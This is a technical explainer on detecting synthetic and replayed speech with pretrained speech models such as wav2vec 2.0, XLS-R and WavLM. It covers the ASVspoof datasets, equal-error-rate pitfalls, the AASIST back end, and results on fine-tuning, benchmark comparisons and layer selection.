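# Detecting synthetic speech with pretrained speech models, and what it can do against voice fraud

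## What is spoofed speech, and how is a detector scored?

Spoofed speech is speech that has been generated, converted or replayed to pass for a real person speaking live. Bona fide speech, also called genuine speech, is spoken into a microphone by a real person. A detector is a program that scores a recording as one or the other, and the research literature often calls it a "countermeasure". Most current detectors contain a pretrained speech model, a large neural network such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, trained first on ordinary human speech and then adapted to this task. Published results for detectors range from near chance to more than 99% accuracy. Part of that spread comes from differences between the detectors, and much of the rest comes from which recordings researchers tested on and how they converted a detector's output into an error rate.

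### How people make spoofed speech

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems turn written text into recorded speech. Older systems offered a fixed set of voices, usually recorded by professional actors. Newer ones can also clone a particular person's voice from a sample of their speech. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes the method now most common in research, "zero-shot" cloning, in which the system receives a few seconds of the target's voice along with the text and works without being modified. The copy can be incomplete. For example, VALL-E, a well-known system that uses a three-second sample, does not reproduce a Scottish accent.

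Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the system outputs the same words in another person's voice. Some systems do this live. One of them, DualVC 3, has a claimed delay of 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which King considers short enough for a conversation. Related tools replace a few words in a genuine recording and leave the rest unchanged.

In a replay attack, the attacker records the victim, perhaps secretly, and plays the recording through a loudspeaker, so no speech generator is needed. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, judged that anyone could carry out a replay attack, whereas synthesis and conversion generally required specialist knowledge. The second judgement is now dated. According to King, practically all large companies in the field, and many small ones, now build custom voices from customers' recordings,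 and the customer needs little or no skill. Human mimics can also imitate a voice, but their speech is real, and detection researchers have given mimicry the least attention.

An attacker may try to fool either a person, who hears the speech in a phone call or a clip on social media, or a speaker-verification system, which automatically checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A bank might pair such a system with a detector. Speech that fools one target does not necessarily fool the other. Early synthetic speech sounded poor by modern standards but still fooled verification systems, because the generators and the verifiers relied on similar statistical models of the voice. Speech must sound natural to fool people, and generators have been able to produce such speech for some years. In listening tests that Wang and colleagues ran in 2019, people could not tell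 some of the spoofed recordings from bona fide ones.

A detector depends on traces that the generator leaves in the audio. Many recent generators use a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a string of discrete codes and can expand the codes back into sound. The codec converts the voice sample into codes, typically for 25 to 100 short frames per second. Given the text and these codes, the generator predicts new codes one at a time, each based on those before it, until it predicts a stop. The codec's decoder then turns the new codes into a waveform. A good decoder can rebuild a real recording almost perfectly from its codes, but the predicted codes deviate from those of real speech, and the deviations end up in the waveform. King concludes that all synthetic speech contains such artefacts, audible or not.

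Internet call services may adopt neural codecs for ordinary conversations, and traces of these codecs would then no longer be evidence of a fake. Replayed speech carries no generator's artefacts, only the effects of an extra loudspeaker, room and microphone.

### Scores, thresholds and the equal error rate

A detector outputs a number for each recording. By the usual convention a higher number means "more likely bona fide". To reach a decision, the operator picks a threshold: the system flags recordings that score below it as spoofed and passes the others. Two kinds of error can follow. The false-positive rate is the share of bona fide recordings that the system wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of spoofed recordings that it wrongly passes. (Papers with roots in speaker verification often name these errors the other way round, so that a "false alarm" is a spoofed recording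 that got through.)

Take ten clips, five of each kind, with invented scores:

- Bona fide: 9.1, 8.4, 7.2, 5.9, 3.8
- Spoofed: 6.3, 4.4, 2.9, 1.7, 0.8

No threshold separates the two groups, because one spoofed clip outscores two genuine ones and another outscores one. Raising the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Bona fide clips flagged | False-positive rate | Spoofed clips passed | False-negative rate |
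|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0% | 6.3 and 4.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 20% | 6.3 and 4.4 | 40% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 20% | 6.3 | 20% |
| 6 | 5.9 and 3.8 | 40% | 6.3 | 20% |
| 7 | 5.9 and 3.8 | 40% | none | 0% |

At a threshold of 5, the two rates are both 20%. This value is the equal error rate (EER), which most detection papers report. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

With a finite set of clips, the two rates may never be exactly equal. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the usual rule, which is to take the mean of the two rates at the threshold where they are closest. If the clip that scored 9.1 were missing, the rates at a threshold of 5 would be 25% and 20%, and the EER would be 22.5%.

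The EER is useful for research. It summarizes the trade-off between the two error rates in one number, and the mix of genuine and spoofed clips in the test does not affect it because each rate is a share of its own class. For the same reason, it does not show how many alarms will be false when fraud is rare.

### The test collections

Most results in this field come from five collections. Three are from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that an international group of speech researchers has run since 2015.

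**ASVspoof 2019 LA** contains studio-quality English speech from 107 speakers and spoofed versions of their voices made with TTS and voice conversion. "LA" stands for logical access, in which the attacker feeds the signal directly into a remote system such as telephone banking. The evaluation set has 7,355 bona fide utterances and 63,882 spoofed ones from 13 attack algorithms, 11 of which do not appear in the training set.

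**ASVspoof 2021 LA and DF** reuse much of this material under harder conditions (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*). For the LA set, the organisers sent genuine and spoofed speech over internet-telephone and public telephone networks. For the DF ("deepfake") set, they compressed the speech with media formats such as MP3 and added material from two voice-conversion competitions, which brought the number of attack algorithms above 100.

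**ASVspoof 5** (2024) replaced the studio voices with audiobook recordings volunteers made on many kinds of device. It has 32 attacks across its three parts, 16 of them in the evaluation part (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). The people who contributed the attacks tuned many of them against trial versions of both speaker-verification systems and detectors.

**In-the-Wild** comes from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and partners. For *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues gathered 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of genuine speech from 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities. The fakes came from online clips openly presented as fake, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. The labels are therefore trustworthy, but the clips' makers were not trying to defraud anyone.

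**Deepfake-Eval-2024** (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is closer to material that has troubled people in practice. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, and several universities assembled 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages from media that users had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Its labels are less certain. When no source settled whether a clip was fake, the researchers labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. They acknowledge that this biases the labels towards fakes that existing detectors can already catch.

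### What the equal error rate does not measure

Finding the threshold of 5 in the example above required labels showing which clips were genuine. Researchers have such labels for their test sets, but a bank or phone company must set its threshold in advance and apply it to calls without knowing which are genuine.

Suppose the same detector, with its threshold set at 5, receives the ten clips over a worse line, and every score drops by three points. The clips keep their order, so a researcher would still measure an EER of 20%, with the two error rates meeting at a threshold of 2 instead of 5. But the operator's threshold is still 5, so three of the five genuine clips now fall below it, a false-positive rate of 60%, while every spoofed clip is caught.

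Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured this effect in SSL-AASIST, a widely used detector built on the pretrained model XLS-R. They set its threshold on ASVspoof 2019 LA, where its EER was 0.21%. On In-the-Wild, that threshold flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech as spoofed and passed only 0.3% of the fakes, although the EER of 11.2% would suggest a weakened but usable system. On a sample of ASVspoof 2021 DF, the same threshold flagged 33.9% of the genuine speech, and the EER was 7.9%. Other detectors may shift by more or less. Zhou and Wang also prove that no transformation that preserves the order of the scores can change the EER, so an EER gives no information about whether a threshold chosen on other data will suit the data being tested.

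A new type of attack can also make a threshold unreliable. In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in detectors, thresholds calibrated on one attack produced false-positive rates above 70% when the attack changed.

Zhou and Wang tried a simple way to reset the threshold from incoming recordings without knowing which are fake, but it works only if the operator already has a fair idea of how common fakes are. They treated the top quarter of scores as bona fide and the bottom quarter as spoofed, then fitted a new boundary between them. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of clips are genuine, this cut the false-positive rate from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the ASVspoof 2021 DF sample, where 96% of clips are spoofed, even the top quarter was mostly fakes, and the adjusted detector accepted every clip as genuine. A more thorough run of the same fitting procedure avoided this failure but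 did no better than leaving the threshold alone.

Some evaluators have responded by changing what they report. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit that runs detectors over many datasets, gives accuracy at a single fixed threshold as its main result. This is closer to real use, but accuracy can also mislead. On a collection that is 96% spoofed, a program that flags every clip is 96% accurate.

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 dropped the EER as their main measure for detectors and adopted a cost. Wang and colleagues assumed that 5% of utterances are spoofed and that passing a fake is ten times as costly as flagging a genuine speaker. After scaling, the formula is

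cost = 1.9 × false-positive rate + false-negative rate,

where 1.9 is (1/10) × (0.95/0.05). False positives carry the greater weight, in spite of their lower individual cost, because genuine speech is so much more common. In the ten-clip example the cost is 0.58 at a threshold of 5 and 0.40 at a threshold of 3, so an operator with these priorities would choose 3 and accept more fakes in order to stop flagging genuine callers.

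Even this measure, in the version used to rank the teams, relies on the labels to find the best threshold after the detector has scored the recordings. The organisers also computed the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, but that result is meaningful only if the detector's scores are calibrated likelihood ratios, meaning that each score correctly gives how much more probable the recording is if the speech is genuine than if it is spoofed. They encouraged teams to submit such scores but did not require them.

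## How does a model trained on ordinary speech learn to recognise fakes?

Labelled recordings of fake speech cover only a few of the ways to make it. The ASVspoof 2019 LA training set, for example, contains fakes from six attack algorithms. A network trained from scratch can learn to separate those six from genuine speech and still do badly on other recordings. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) presented a compact detector, also called AASIST, with an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 LA evaluation set. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) tested the same design on ASVspoof 2021 and reported an EER of 11.47% on the telephone speech of the LA set and 21.06% on the more varied DF set.

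With pretraining, the network starts instead from what it has learned from thousands of hours of unlabelled speech.

### wav2vec 2.0: learning by filling gaps

The method comes from speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful and transcripts are scarce. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained a network at Facebook AI on 53,000 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. Ten minutes of transcribed speech, plus a separate language model, then brought its word error rate on clearly read English down to 4.8%. The pretraining exercise hides parts of a recording and trains the network to identify what belongs there:

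1. A convolutional encoder, a stack of seven layers of short filters that slide along the waveform, turns the sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The layers move in strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320 samples. At 16,000 samples per second, this gives one vector every 20 milliseconds, and each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound.
2. A quantiser converts each vector into a discrete code. It has two codebooks of 320 learned entries, picks one entry from each and combines the pair, so at most 102,400 codes are possible. These codes are the answers to the exercise.
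3. A masking step hides about half of the encoder's vectors from the next stage. It picks 6.5% of the time steps at random and, from each of them, overwrites ten steps in a row with one learned filler vector. Some stretches overlap, and the average gap lasts about 300 milliseconds, roughly a syllable. The quantiser still receives the original vectors.
4. A transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, takes the sequence with its gaps and outputs a "context vector" for each time step.
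5. For each hidden step, the training program compares the context vector with 101 candidate codes: the true one and 100 distractors from other hidden steps in the same recording. It then adjusts the network to bring the context vector closer to the true code and further from the distractors.

The contrastive loss measures how far the network is from the right answer at one hidden step:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q) / κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′) / κ) ]

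- c is the context vector for the hidden step.
- q is the true code for that step.
- q′ stands for each of the 101 candidates in turn, and Σ adds up their terms.
- sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites.
- κ (kappa) is a fixed "temperature" of 0.1, which magnifies differences in similarity.

The fraction inside the brackets is the probability that the network gives to the true code. If all 101 candidates are equally similar to c, the probability is 1/101 and the loss is 4.6. If training raises the true code's similarity to 0.8 while every distractor stays at 0.3, the probability becomes e⁸ / (e⁸ + 100e³), about 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.5. With κ at 1 instead of 0.1, the same similarities would give a probability of only 0.016.

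The distractors come from the same recording, so all the candidates share a speaker, a room and a microphone, which give little help in choosing between them. To achieve a low loss, the network has to produce a context vector that reflects which sound fits the gap. Baevski and colleagues also added a smaller second term to the loss, which rises if the network relies on only a few codebook entries.

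This objective does not train the model to recognise fakes. A detector built on wav2vec 2.0 keeps the encoder and the transformer, drops the quantiser, and uses the transformer's output as a description of the recording.

### HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) keeps the encoder, masking and transformer but replaces the choice among candidates with a labelling task, which needs no distractors or codebooks. Before training, a standard clustering algorithm sorts short frames of speech into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the network learns to predict the group of each hidden frame. The researchers then cluster the network's own internal features into 500 groups and train again on these improved labels. The groups do not have to match real speech sounds, as long as similar sounds consistently land in the same group.

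Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) added denoising to HuBERT's task in *WavLM*. They mixed background noise or a second speaker into some training clips, always over less than half of the clip, and trained the network to predict the labels of the original speech. They also wanted to rely less on audiobooks, which made up most of the data for earlier models, so their 94,000 hours of English include podcasts, YouTube clips and recordings from the European Parliament.

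XLS-R (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is trained with the same objective as wav2vec 2.0 but on far more varied data. It uses 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. Of those hours, 372,000 come from the European Parliament and only about 1,000 are telephone conversations. 88 of the languages have less than 100 hours each. English has about 69,500 hours, while Hindi has 65. Training samples the languages with fewer hours more often than their share of the data, which reduces the imbalance between languages but does not remove it.

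### From features to a score

In Tak and colleagues' detector, XLS-R turns a four-second clip into 201 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. An added layer shortens each vector to 128 numbers, and the back end reduces the sequence to one score. The simplest back end averages the vectors over time and takes a weighted sum of the result. Wang and Yamagishi (2021), in *Investigating self-supervised front ends for speech spoofing countermeasures*, compared this with two deeper designs. One first passes the vectors through recurrent layers, which process them in order and carry information along the sequence. The other adds a convolutional network before the recurrent layers.

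Researchers train the back end on clips labelled bona fide or spoofed. They can leave the pretrained front end frozen, so that only the back end changes, or fine-tune it, so that the labelled clips alter both parts. (Some add a broader supervised stage before this one, called post-training.)

AASIST is a more elaborate back end, designed to find traces that a generator may leave in particular frequency bands, at particular moments, or in some combination of the two. The original version has its own small front end, which turns the waveform into a map of time against frequency. AASIST builds two sets of points, called nodes, from this map. Each time node holds the strongest values at one moment across all frequencies, and each frequency node holds the strongest values in one band across the whole clip.

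Each node is linked to all the others in its set. Graph attention computes a weight for each link from the two nodes it joins, then updates each node with a weighted mix of the others. A feature at the start of a clip can therefore affect how the detector treats a related feature near the end. AASIST then scores the nodes and discards the lowest-scoring ones. According to *SpAArSIST* (2026), this concentrates later processing on the most suspicious parts of the signal.

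AASIST then joins the two sets, so that time nodes also link to frequency nodes. It calculates the weights differently for time–time, frequency–frequency and mixed links, because the two sets hold different kinds of information. One extra node, the "stack node", collects information from all the others and sends none back. Two copies of this stage run side by side, and AASIST keeps the larger value at each position, which lets each copy specialise in different traces. The last layer computes the score from the maximum and average of the remaining nodes, together with the stack node.

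Jung and colleagues removed these components one at a time. The full system had an average EER of 1.13% on ASVspoof 2019 LA over three training runs. The average rose to 1.44% without the separate link weights, 1.35% without the parallel copies and 1.21% without the stack node. These increases are at most about as large as the difference between the full system's average and its best run, which had an EER of 0.83%.

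When XLS-R replaces the original front end, its 128 learned features take the place of the frequency bands, so the "frequency" nodes no longer correspond to actual frequencies. XLS-R also makes the detector much larger, since the original AASIST has 297,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and even the smallest XLS-R has about 300 million.

### The 2022 experiment

Tak and colleagues joined XLS-R to AASIST and fine-tuned the two together. They trained the combined model only on the clean speech of ASVspoof 2019 LA and tested it on ASVspoof 2021. They also made two other changes.

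The first was an attention layer between the front end and AASIST. It takes a weighted sum across time or frequency, using learned weights, whereas the original takes the strongest values.

The second was RawBoost, a method of distorting the training clips so that a detector does not come to depend on clean sound. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, designed it with telephone calls in mind, and it needs no recordings of real noise or real phone lines. It offers three kinds of distortion:

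- Random filters weaken some frequency bands and add harmonics (extra tones at multiples of the original frequencies), much as codecs and transmission equipment do.
- Sudden jolts in up to 10% of the samples, scaled to the signal, imitate clipping and poor microphones.
- Steady background noise, 10 to 40 decibels below the speech, imitates electrical interference and loose connections.

Combining the filters and the jolts cut the EER of RawNet2, an older detector without pretraining, from 9.50% to 5.31% on ASVspoof 2021 LA.

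For the combined system, Tak and colleagues reported the following EERs, each from the best of three training runs:

| Training set-up | LA, AASIST's own front end | LA, XLS-R | DF, AASIST's own front end | DF, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.47% | 6.15% | 21.06% | 7.69% |
| With attention layer | 8.73% | 4.48% | 23.22% | 4.57% |
| With attention layer and RawBoost | 7.65% | 0.82% | 24.42% | 2.85% |

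At the time, 0.82% and 2.85% were the lowest published EERs for the two test sets. The averages over three runs were 1.00% and 3.69%.

The new front end alone nearly halved the error on LA, but on speech sent over the public telephone network it raised the EER from 15.64% to 19.09%. Adding the attention layer to the basic XLS-R system brought this down to 7.84%, and adding RawBoost brought it down to 0.56%. AASIST itself mattered less, since a much simpler back end, consisting of a pooling step, one graph layer and one linear layer, still gave EERs of 1.19% on LA and 4.38% on DF.

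The DF result depended on choosing the right distortion. Tak and colleagues used the filters and jolts for LA and the steady noise for DF, because each suited its test set. When they trained with the LA distortions and tested on DF, the EER was 6.64%, higher than the 4.57% they got without RawBoost. The operator of a real system may not know which distortions to prepare for.

The comparison with earlier detectors was also uneven, as Tak and colleagues acknowledged. The 2021 challenge rules, described by Liu and colleagues, barred competitors from using outside speech, but XLS-R had been trained on 436,000 hours of it. Because the LA test set reuses the speakers and attack algorithms of the 2019 evaluation set, the 0.82% error rate mostly reflects resistance to telephone coding. The DF set was the better test of unfamiliar material.

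Later papers call this combination SSL-AASIST, the detector whose threshold failed on In-the-Wild in Zhou and Wang's test.

### Does broad exposure to speech limit overfitting?

Tak and colleagues hypothesised that pretraining would help by reducing overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. A detector trained from scratch on only six attack algorithms can come to rely on any feature that happens to separate those six from genuine speech. A pretrained network already has features that describe many voices and recording conditions, so it may need only small adjustments to separate genuine speech from fakes.

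If this is right, pretraining should make little difference on test data that resembles the training data and a large difference elsewhere. Wang and Yamagishi had already published results that fit this pattern. They trained every detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA, three times each, and used XLSR, the forerunner of XLS-R. Their baseline had a fixed formula as its front end, which summarises the energy in each frequency band. The table gives the range of EERs over the three runs:

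| Front end | Back end | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | deepest | 3.0–3.3% | 20.4–27.1% | 23.1–27.2% |
| XLSR, frozen | averaging | 16.0–17.0% | 20.3–21.5% | 18.9–19.8% |
| XLSR, frozen | deepest | 1.5–3.8% | 11.0–20.7% | 7.1–11.4% |
| XLSR, fine-tuned | averaging | 2.0–2.3% | 7.4–8.0% | 5.0–6.1% |
| XLSR, fine-tuned | deepest | 2.3–3.1% | 7.2–7.6% | 5.4–6.7% |

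With the deepest back end, the fixed formula and the fine-tuned XLSR have nearly the same EER on 2019 LA, but the fixed formula's EER is about four times as high on 2021 DF.

Another of their comparisons tests the effect of breadth more directly. Two versions of wav2vec 2.0 each had 317 million parameters, but one had trained only on audiobooks and the other on audiobooks, telephone conversations and volunteers' recordings. With both models frozen, the EERs on 2021 DF were 18.7–20.8% for the audiobook model and 7.4–9.3% for the other. The second model had also trained on more speech in total, so the experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity. It does show that a large model and a large amount of speech are not enough by themselves.

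### Freezing or fine-tuning

If the network is useful because of what it learned from ordinary speech, further training on a few kinds of fake could erase that knowledge, and freezing the front end would be safer.

Wang and Yamagishi's results mostly favour fine-tuning. The deepest back end did well with the frozen features on 2019 LA, so those features clearly contained useful information, but simple averaging could not extract it. After fine-tuning, averaging worked about as well as the deepest back end. A notable exception was A11, an attack in the 2019 test set that was absent from the training data. On A11, fine-tuning with the deepest back end raised the average EER from 2.6% to 12.9%, while the fixed formula had an EER of 0.2%. Fine-tuning improved the results on A11 with the other two back ends, so the problem was specific to fine-tuning with the deepest one.

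In *Towards Scalable AASIST*, Viakhirev, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on ASVspoof 5. The EER was 27.58% for AASIST without pretraining, 21.67% with a fine-tuned XLS-R front end and 8.76% with a frozen one. They argue that the ASVspoof 5 training set is tiny compared with the pretraining data, so fine-tuning overwrites general knowledge of speech with peculiarities of one collection. But fine-tuning had worked on ASVspoof 2019 LA, whose training set has six spoofing systems compared with eight in ASVspoof 5, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

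The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, is a more likely cause. Wang and Yamagishi fine-tuned at a rate of 0.000001 and noted that 0.0003, the rate they used for their baseline, had caused overfitting. Tak and colleagues also chose 0.000001 to avoid overfitting. The only rate that Viakhirev and colleagues give is 0.0001, a hundred times higher. Training at that rate could quickly destroy what XLS-R had learned, and the fine-tuned detector's EER is much closer to that of AASIST without pretraining than to that of the frozen version. The absence of RawBoost and similar distortions cannot explain the reversal, since Wang and Yamagishi did not use them either. If the learning rate is the cause, the result supports the hypothesis about broad exposure and counts only against careless fine-tuning. But Viakhirev and colleagues report no run at a lower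 rate, so this explanation remains untested on ASVspoof 5.

In a more recent comparison, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) did use the low learning rate, 0.000001, for both frozen and fine-tuned versions of XLS-R. They trained with RawBoost and used a predecessor of AASIST as the back end. Fine-tuning gave the lower detection cost on both test sets: 0.004 against 0.109 on ASVspoof 2019 LA and 0.302 against 0.736 on ASVspoof 2021 LA. This comparison may instead be unfair to the frozen versions, because their back end starts from random values and has to do all the learning, which is slow at such a low rate. Wang and Yamagishi, who trained the frozen versions at the higher rate, found a smaller gap with their deepest back end.

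Rubio and colleagues also tested whether the detectors relied on silence, since genuine and spoofed clips in the 2019 training data contain different amounts of it. They added four seconds of digital silence to the end of each spoofed clip in the 2019 test set, without changing the speech. Their figures imply that the cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.18 for the fine-tuned detector and from 0.109 to about 0.26 for the frozen one. These rises are similar in absolute terms, although the first is 45-fold and the second less than threefold. With white noise instead of silence, the frozen detector did slightly better than the fine-tuned one, at 0.15 against 0.18. Much of the fine-tuned detector's lead on ASVspoof 2019 LA therefore came from the pauses around the speech, a cue that other recordings may not contain.

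## Which pretrained models detect best, and what do they pick up?

Freezing the front end often lowers accuracy, but it makes pretrained models easier to compare. If every model stays unchanged and feeds the same back end, differences in error rate come mainly from what each model learned from ordinary speech.

### Twenty models and one small classifier

Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 20 models in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*. Their benchmark, Spoof-SUPERB, is named after an older set of tests for speech models. The back end takes a weighted sum of the model's layers, shortens each vector to 256 numbers, averages the vectors over the clip and computes a score with a few small layers. They trained the back end once per model, using only the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set.

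The models fall into three groups by pretraining task. "Discriminative" models, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, are trained to identify the right code or label for a stretch of speech. "Generative" models, which are mostly older and smaller, are trained to reconstruct the sound itself, and two "hybrid" models are trained to do both. The baseline is a filter bank, a fixed formula much like the baseline Wang and Yamagishi used.

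The table gives EERs for the three best models, the best generative model (DeCoAR 2.0) and the baseline. Famous Figures contains real and cloned speech from public figures, and the "degraded" set consists of 2019 LA clips with added background chatter and echo.

| Test set | XLS-R | UniSpeech-SAT | WavLM Large | DeCoAR 2.0 | Filter bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 42.8% |
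| ASVspoof 2019 LA, degraded | 9.4% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 22.1% | 47.7% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 14.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 12.4% | 43.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.5% | 19.0% | 44.8% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 29.6% | 49.8% |
| In-the-Wild | 20.1% | 16.8% | 24.3% | 35.0% | 48.4% |
| Famous Figures | 29.6% | 46.6% | 35.4% | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 45.4% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
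| Mean | 17.4% | 19.5% | 20.6% | 28.7% | 46.5% |

XLS-R's EER rises from 2.0% on the 2019 data, which resembles its training set, to 20.1% on In-the-Wild and 45.4%, little better than guessing, on Deepfake-Eval-2024. No model did well on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where the lowest EER was 40.2%, from a hybrid model called SSAST. SSAST's EER on In-the-Wild was 47.1%.

XLS-R's first place also depends heavily on one test, Famous Figures. Without it, XLS-R and UniSpeech-SAT both have a mean EER of about 15.6%. The gap between these two and the generative models is much more reliable.

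Ali and colleagues attribute the best results to model size and multilingual pretraining. The evidence for size is mixed. HuBERT Large had a lower mean EER than HuBERT Base (22.7% against 25.9%), but the large and base versions of wav2vec 2.0 were nearly equal, at 28.6% and 28.4%. The evidence for varied data is better. XLS-R matches wav2vec 2.0 Large in size and training objective, but its mean EER is 11 points lower. However, XLS-R was also pretrained on about seven times as many hours of speech, so this comparison, like Wang and Yamagishi's test of breadth, doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

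These figures compare representations under one simple back end, and the same models can make better detectors. Tak and colleagues' fine-tuned XLS-R had an EER of 0.82% on ASVspoof 2021 LA, against 14.1% here. The filter bank shows the effect of the back end more clearly, with an EER of 42.8% on 2019 LA here, while Wang and Yamagishi got about 3% from a similar fixed formula with a deeper back end. Averaging over the clip discards changes over time, which a pretrained model, unlike a filter bank, has already summarised in its vectors.

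XLS-R can keep its lead over HuBERT after fine-tuning. In *Evidence Subspace Projection*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both models, once on ASVspoof 2019 LA and once on ASVspoof 5, and tested each version on four ASVspoof sets. XLS-R had the lower EER in all eight comparisons.

The ASVspoof 5 row needs caution because its audiobook recordings come from Multilingual LibriSpeech, which is also part of XLS-R's pretraining data. XLS-R may therefore have already processed some of the test recordings. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the possible overlap but point out that XLS-R and WavLM also do well on other collections. The organisers removed speakers who appear in LibriSpeech, the only pretraining data of wav2vec 2.0 Base. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 was trained on Libri-Light, which the challenge rules barred because of overlap. In Ali and colleagues' table, the large version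 still did slightly worse than Base on ASVspoof 5, at 20.0% against 18.7%, so overlap does not guarantee a large advantage.

### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

In the closed condition of the ASVspoof 5 challenge, teams could use only the challenge's own training data. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pretrained models, as long as neither the outside data nor the models' training data overlapped with the evaluation set. This rule excluded XLS-R and WavLM Large, so many teams used smaller models such as wav2vec 2.0 Base.

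Wang and colleagues report that the best closed entry had an EER of 8.61% and the best open entry 2.59%. The two baselines, AASIST and RawNet2, had 29.12% and 36.04%. The top entries in both conditions combined several detectors. The gap between the two conditions was wider among entries that teams identified as single detectors. The best closed one had an EER of 23.63%, and the best open one, which used a pretrained model, had 5.56%. The team that came second in the closed condition, with 9.18%, also entered the open condition without a pretrained model, where it got 9.18% again and placed 26th of 34.

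Open entries could also use more labelled fakes, so pretraining does not explain all of their success. In *Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge* (2024), one team tried adding earlier ASVspoof data and two newer collections. In *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues combined pretrained models with data from previous challenges and new vocoders, the components that turn acoustic features into a waveform.

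Such additions can make a large difference. In *WavLM model ensemble for audio deepfake detection*, Combei, Stan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned WavLM Base on 27,000 clips from ASVspoof 5 and measured an EER of 4.16% on a sample of the development set. The EER fell to 0.61% when they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on 31,000 clips, more than half of them from other collections, and added noise or echo to some of the genuine ones. The error was much higher on the full evaluation set, where the team's entry, which combined four versions of WavLM Base, had an EER of 17.08%.

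The winning open entry would have accepted every fake as genuine at the threshold the challenge organisers fixed in advance, because its designers had scaled the scores between 0 and 1, while the threshold assumed likelihood ratios on a logarithmic scale. The third-placed team's scores were much closer to that scale, and its detection cost rose only from 0.094 at the best possible threshold to 0.138 at the fixed one.

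Error rates on this evaluation set have since fallen much further. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a detection company, reports an EER of 0.14% and cites leaderboard results of 0.38% to 0.79% for four competing commercial products. The challenge restricted the training data that entries could use, so the drop from 2.59% doesn't show how much detector design alone has improved.

### Which layers hold the evidence

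XLS-R has 24 transformer layers, and each produces a description of the clip. Early layers mostly capture acoustic detail, middle ones capture speech sounds and intonation, and late ones reflect the structure of language. A back end that receives only the last layer can therefore miss traces of synthesis that are clearer in earlier layers.

Spoof-SUPERB's back end learns one weight per layer and applies the same weights to every clip. Sensitive Layer Selection (SLS), a 2024 method, adjusts the weights dynamically. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) explains that SLS gives more weight to the layers that best separate genuine speech from fakes. According to Ali and colleagues, XLS-R with SLS was the first detector with an EER below 2% on ASVspoof 2021 DF.

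Weights learned this way depend on the training data, and a layer that works well there may fail elsewhere. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore tested each layer separately before building a detector:

1. They ran the ASVspoof 2019 LA training clips through the frozen model and summarised each layer's output by its mean, spread, maximum and minimum over time.
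2. For each layer, they trained a "probe", a small classifier made of decision trees, on these summaries.
3. They tested every probe on six collections and ranked the layers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on genuine and fake speech.
4. They trained a new back end, with 1.34 million parameters, on the best four layers.

For XLS-R, the best layers were 19, 6, 17 and 7, with accuracies of 76% to 79%, and the last two layers were the worst. WavLM Large did best at layers 7 to 10, and the older XLSR at layers 14, 17, 20 and 21, so a choice of layers that works for one model may fail on another. Within XLS-R, the exact layers mattered less than the region they came from. Seven alternative selections from the middle and late regions gave results within the normal variation between training runs, and layers 6 and 19 alone did as well as all four.

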